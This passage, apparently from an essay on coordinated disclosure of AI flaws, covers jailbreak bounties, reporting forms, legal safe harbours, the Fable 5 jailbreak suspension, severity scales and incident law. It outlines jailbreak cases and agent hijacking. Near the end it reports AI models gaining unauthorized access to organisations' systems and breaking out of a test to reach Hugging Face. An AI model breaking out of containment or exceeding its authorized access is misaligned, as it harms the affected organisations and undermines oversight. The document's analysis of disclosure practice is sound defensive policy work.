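
Waiting for the developer therefore achieves less with an open-weight model, and secrecy is less effective too. The operator of a hosted service can notice repeated probing and cut it off, which was the exception Swire allowed in 2004. But nobody can watch an attacker who experiments on his own machine. If the attack also works on hosted models, he can develop it in private and use it on them later. For open-weight models, it makes sense to promptly warn the companies that build on them and to keep withholding any method that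 would mainly help people misuse their own copies.

### A severe flaw that nobody can fix

Suppose a researcher discovers, after a year of specialized work, a way to make nearly every large model give dangerous help. No developer knows how to prevent it without making the models far less useful. Under the norm, she should keep the flaw secret until a fix exists, because few people could find it. But the norm doesn't cover what she should do when no fix is coming.

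If she told nobody, there would be about a 25 per cent chance, at RAND's rate, that somebody else would find the flaw within five years, and AI tools may help people find it much sooner. Meanwhile, developers would keep connecting vulnerable models to more systems, and nobody would look for a defence. Permanent secrecy makes sense only if even the developers could do nothing useful with the information, which she is in a poor position to judge.

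Telling only the developers lets them watch for the attack, restrict who can use the most capable models and look for a fix. But this embargo has no end date. If each of ten developers has a 0.05 per cent daily chance of leaking the secret, as in the earlier embargo example, the chance of a leak is 36 per cent within 90 days and 84 per cent within a year. Developers may also prefer to keep quiet about the flaw and go on selling the product, as software vendors did before full disclosure.

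She could instead announce that the flaw exists without revealing the method. Hospitals and governments could then decide not to rely on the models for certain tasks. But attackers would learn from the announcement that a search will succeed, and the developers may dismiss the flaw as theoretical, as Intel did when Niels Ferguson withheld his work on HDCP. Independent testers could prevent such a dismissal by confirming the flaw in private and publishing only their conclusion.

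Full publication has a precedent in mechanical locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could derive the master key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show how costly a fix can be when people have to replace physical equipment. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but publication at least let building owners decide whether the convenience of master keys was worth the risk. That argument is weaker for a jailbreak that harms people who never chose to use the model, because they can't protect themselves by giving it up.

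For a flaw this severe, the researcher should tell the developers first, give them time to restrict access, and then publish a warning that independent testers have confirmed. She should keep the method secret unless somebody else publishes it, attacks show that criminals have it, or a defence removes nearly all the danger. She should also reconsider on set dates, perhaps every three months, and test again whether a public AI tool can find the flaw. If it can, withholding the method protects few people, and defenders without the details may be worse off than the attackers.

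A flaw that exists in only one hosted model disappears when the company retires that model, so waiting a year before publishing may be enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product by 29 November 2025, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues sent their report, though they didn't say that the report was the reason. A flaw that developers reproduce in each new model, or one in an open-weight model, can outlast any deadline the finder sets.

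## How flaws in AI systems are reported and published

The finder of the archive flaw knows roughly where to send her report because software vendors have been receiving such reports for decades. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may learn that some of their security teams don't accept jailbreaks and that each company has its own form. *FLARE-AI* reports that researchers repeatedly asked its team where to report flaws affecting several developers. The answer was often several places, each with different requirements. Many finders post their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them to the companies.

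### Adapting software disclosure to AI

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It keeps the private report and later publication used for software flaws, and adds ways of deciding whether a model's behaviour is a flaw. Developers would write fuller model cards, the documents that describe a model and its intended uses, so that outsiders have a standard to judge the model by. If many people used the model for something the developer hadn't foreseen, that use would also be in scope. For example, a developer that described its chatbot as entertainment couldn't dismiss a report about bad medical advice if half its customers were asking medical questions.

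An independent panel would settle disputes. Software has a partial precedent. The Apache Software Foundation handles reports about its own projects, and a finder can appeal to MITRE, which manages CVE numbering. But a CVE dispute is usually about code that both sides can inspect. A panel judging a claim that an AI system is biased would need the developer's data, and a developer facing an embarrassing report has little reason to share it.

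The proposal also includes automated checks that reproduce a reported problem. These would be most useful for hosted models, because users usually can't see which version they are using, and once the company changes the model, outsiders can't show that the flaw ever existed.

"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer it affects. The centre would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. Legal protection is more urgent for AI than for most software because testing a hosted model has to be done on the company's machines and under its terms, while the person who found the archive flaw can test a copy of the server at home.

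### One form for many recipients

Shayne Longpre was also a lead writer of *FLARE-AI*, which describes a working version of the standard report. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases. Only three let the finder stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for one run by MITRE.

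Long forms discourage finders, but short ones often omit information that engineers need. Developers told the team they need to know the model's version and whether the finder accessed it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left these details to a free-text box. Only Google and CERT/CC asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

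A finder who reported one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would have to complete 30 or 31 required fields. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 24 optional ones. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the finder can download the finished report or choose which developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases to send it to. The system doesn't store a copy by default, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

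The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, nine of whom worked for AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team made changes. These trials are good evidence that the form is usable. The team left it to later research to test whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner.

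Easier reporting could also worsen the overload of reports and the risk of leaks. Maintainers of ordinary software already receive more reports than they can read, and a form that reaches dozens of organisations at once could spread worthless reports as easily as good ones. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, as in an embargo. Some possible recipients run public databases, so a finder with an unfixed jailbreak would do better to report it first to the affected developers and a coordinator, and to the databases later.

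### What developers accept now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reward reports about their AI products, but their terms vary. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and the rules for its public bounty, which date from May 2026, set out its general terms. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of a separate programme for jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety problems in March to complement its older one for security.

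| Programme | Are jailbreaks in scope? | When may the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | No, but the company takes them by email | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Yes, if they are universal and reveal details about biological threats | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Only in occasional private campaigns | The announcement gives no date |
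| Google, AI programme | It accepts three of four kinds of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere | Google allows publication, according to *FLARE-AI* |

OpenAI and Anthropic understandably keep most jailbreaks out of their public bounties, because anyone can produce endless examples of a chatbot being rude or repeating something a search engine would find. OpenAI specifically excludes such examples. Both companies prefer to pay a selected group to look for dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme pays for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. Its top reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, and has since risen to $35,000.

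OpenAI's safety bounty rules suit flaws that behave like software bugs. The bounty covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An email that succeeds one time in ten would not qualify, though an attacker who sent it to 20 employees would have an 88 per cent chance of fooling at least one agent, if each attempt is independent. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition lets the company pay for problems it can solve, but it excludes flaws nobody knows how to fix, which most need a reporting channel.

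Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports through several channels, and an outsider could easily choose the wrong one. Its disclosure policy gives one email address, the public bounty gives another, and the jailbreak bounty requires an application. In mid-2026 the company added a channel for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its Fable 5 model. It had closed its older disclosure programme in May and sent finders to the public bounty.

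None of these published terms sets a date after which the finder may publish regardless of what the developer has done. Anthropic's policy requires the finder to wait for written notice but sets no deadline for giving it, although the company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. From January 2027, Anthropic will give other vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find. A similar deadline for flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic would be reasonable, at least for ordinary security bugs, which are no harder to fix on an AI company's website than on any other.

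### The dispute over secrecy in jailbreak bounties

People who join Anthropic's jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even one that no longer works, or describe the filters or the test questions. Anthropic may keep and publish everything they submit.

The reasons for secrecy are stronger here than for most software vendors. The test questions concern biological threats, so a transcript of a successful attack could be dangerous in itself. Details of the filters would help people get around them. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another company's, or work again with small changes. In the earlier model, if a fix removes only part of the harm, publishing the method adds harm for as long as people use the system.

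Researchers complain that a developer with no deadline is under no pressure to fix anything. The same complaint led to full disclosure in the 1990s. A confidentiality agreement makes it hard to check, because outsiders can't see whether a developer such as Anthropic fixes every reported jailbreak within a week or leaves some open for a year. Developers have other reasons to act, since a jailbreak that led to a disaster would hurt them far more than a bounty payment. But software vendors also had reasons to protect their customers, and many still ignored private reports.

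The reasons for keeping the method, the questions and the filters secret hardly apply to the fact that someone reported a universal jailbreak on a certain date, or to how long it kept working. An agreement could let the finder publish those facts after 90 days, confirmed by an independent tester, while the method stays secret. It could also let her publish a hash of her report on the day she sends it, as Anthropic does for flaws in other people's software. The developer would then face some public pressure, and an attacker would learn little beyond the fact that a jailbreak was possible, which most attackers already assume.

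A finder who doesn't want to sign the programme's agreement can still email her jailbreak to Anthropic, but she gives up the reward and her legal position becomes less clear.

### Legal protection for people who test AI

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, which is known as a safe harbour. Whether the finder acted in good faith is left to Anthropic's "sole determination". The policy also excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks in the same document, but a lawyer could reasonably tell an outsider that the safe harbour may not protect the work needed to find one. Members of the jailbreak bounty are in a better position, because Anthropic gives them free access to a model for authorized testing.

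No company can promise what a prosecutor or another company will do. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy on how prosecutors should treat good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* notes that this policy doesn't bind courts, private litigants or the states. It also reports a campaign group's complaint that Britain, unlike Australia, Germany and several other countries, has no legal defence for such research.

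Copyright law is a further risk for researchers. The American statute that led Niels Ferguson to withhold his work on HDCP in 2001 has an exemption for good-faith security research, but supporters must win its renewal every three years. Petitions for the 2027 to 2030 term were due on 24 August 2026. Some researchers also want an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI. The security exemption may not cover someone who tests a hiring model for bias, because that work doesn't involve looking for a way to break in.

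A legal safe harbour that covers only security testing therefore leaves out many of the people Cattell and colleagues had in mind. Developers could partly fix this by extending their safe harbours to tests for bias, data leaks and jailbreaks, on conditions such as testers stopping once the flaw is clear and not keeping other people's data. Developers could still act against criminals, who rarely report the flaws they find.

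### Who tells the other developers

When a flaw affects several AI services, Anthropic asks the finder to report it to each company separately. It promises never to restrict these reports. This matters because a bounty that stopped the finder from warning competitors would leave their users exposed. But the finder still has to contact each company, and if she reports to only one, the others may not learn of the flaw.

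Developers could pass the warning on themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* drew on a consultation with someone from the Forum but still found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Private exchanges may leave little evidence, so they could still be common, but a finder can't rely on them.

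CERT/CC accepts reports about any system and already knows how to run an embargo among competitors. In 2019 it published a note about a way around Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, which the security company Skylight Cyber had found. The flaw never received a CVE number. A CVE entry requires a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, and it is debatable whether fooling a classifier does any of these. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE entries for flaws in machine-learning systems themselves. EchoLeak received one in 2025 because attackers could use it to steal confidential data. A biased hiring model would probably still not get one, which is why Cattell and colleagues proposed a parallel list called Common Flaws and Exposures.

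Government institutes that test AI models have also begun to find flaws. On 30 April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to *Policy Pulse*, the institute's testers had developed a universal jailbreak that produced harmful answers to every malicious hacking question they tried. This took experts six hours. Many professional teams could repeat the work, though few amateurs could, so the method is unlikely to stay secret for long. *Policy Pulse* argued that such a jailbreak is a coordination problem because it affects everyone who builds on the model, and that existing reporting forms and deadlines weren't designed to handle it.

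A jailbreak that is kept confidential needs independent testing, and institutes are well placed to do it because their staff can check the finder's claim. But they depend on developers for early access to models, so they have some reason to avoid a dispute with them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security teams. Three days later, the American government responded to a jailbreak report by barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

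A flaw report almost certainly caused the US government's order to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so at first the company could offer only its own understanding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relayed a similar account from the Wall Street Journal, in which Amazon's chief executive and White House officials met shortly after the discovery and the officials then decided to block access.

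The jailbreak was little more than a request to "fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft specialist, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Both judgements come from Anthropic or someone it asked to help, and the government hasn't published its reasoning. If Anthropic's tests are right, though, the suspension denied attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere.

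Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the filter also rejects more harmless requests. A patch for the archive flaw wouldn't have this drawback, because almost no honest customer needs a file name that points outside the upload folder. Programmers, however, routinely ask AI models to fix their code.

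The case also weakens the claim that only publication can make a developer act. Anthropic had a new filter within three weeks, although nobody had published Amazon's full method when the order came. But few finders can get the White House's attention, and the government applied pressure without a published standard. *Policy Pulse* complained that it had used export control with no technical threshold and no visible route of appeal. A researcher who worries that her report might shut down a product used by millions could keep quiet, and a developer with the same worry has less reason to share reports with officials. Anthropic has nevertheless promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

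### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on when a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic published a version in July that runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero.

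The first score depends on what else is available at the time. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner can find it today, so the same output scores zero. The Amazon report would score very low on this measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct.

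The fourth score, discoverability, measures the same thing as the first half of the disclosure norm. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if "a trusted reporter" is keeping it confidential. These rules conflict when someone privately reports a simple trick to the developer. For example, anyone could easily stumble on a request to fix some code, but Amazon's researchers could have kept it confidential.

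Scoring confidentiality this way also penalizes finders who cooperate. A report is rated less severe if the finder keeps the jailbreak secret than if she publishes it, so it may wait longer for a fix. The developer can raise a rating at its discretion, for example when no fix is in sight, but it would be simpler to score only how hard the jailbreak is to find and to record separately who knows about it. If thousands of people could discover a jailbreak this week, it needs a quick response even if the first finder can be trusted to keep it secret.

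### When a flaw becomes an incident

A flaw report describes something that could go wrong, while an incident report describes a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, as *FLARE-AI* defines an incident. The file server had a flaw from the day a programmer forgot to check file names, but an incident would begin only when somebody used the flaw against a customer. Anthropic's incident report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations during security tests.

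The case for delaying disclosure is much weaker after an incident, because the victims need to check for damage and change their passwords. The developer can tell them what happened to their systems without telling the public how to repeat it. Outsiders can often find a flaw, but usually only the developer has the records that show an incident, so the law has focused on requiring developers to report incidents.

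California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm isn't a critical safety incident, so a developer that receives a report of one doesn't have to tell the state.

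The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows two days for a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These duties also start with harm or a breach. Neither law sets a deadline for developers to answer someone who reports an unexploited flaw.

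An affected country may not learn of an incident for months. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI notified Australia of access that had taken place in June and that the company had learned of in August. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI learned of the access one to three months after it happened and told Australia 10 to 40 days after that. A five-day limit would have required faster notice, and so would a 15-day limit unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. California's law wouldn't have required OpenAI to notify Australia even if the event had met the law's definition, because it requires a report to California and not to the country affected.

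A time limit that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not shorten the weeks before discovery. To find incidents sooner, developers have to search their own records, and one company's disclosure can prompt others to do the same. Anthropic found its three incidents in a review that it began after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
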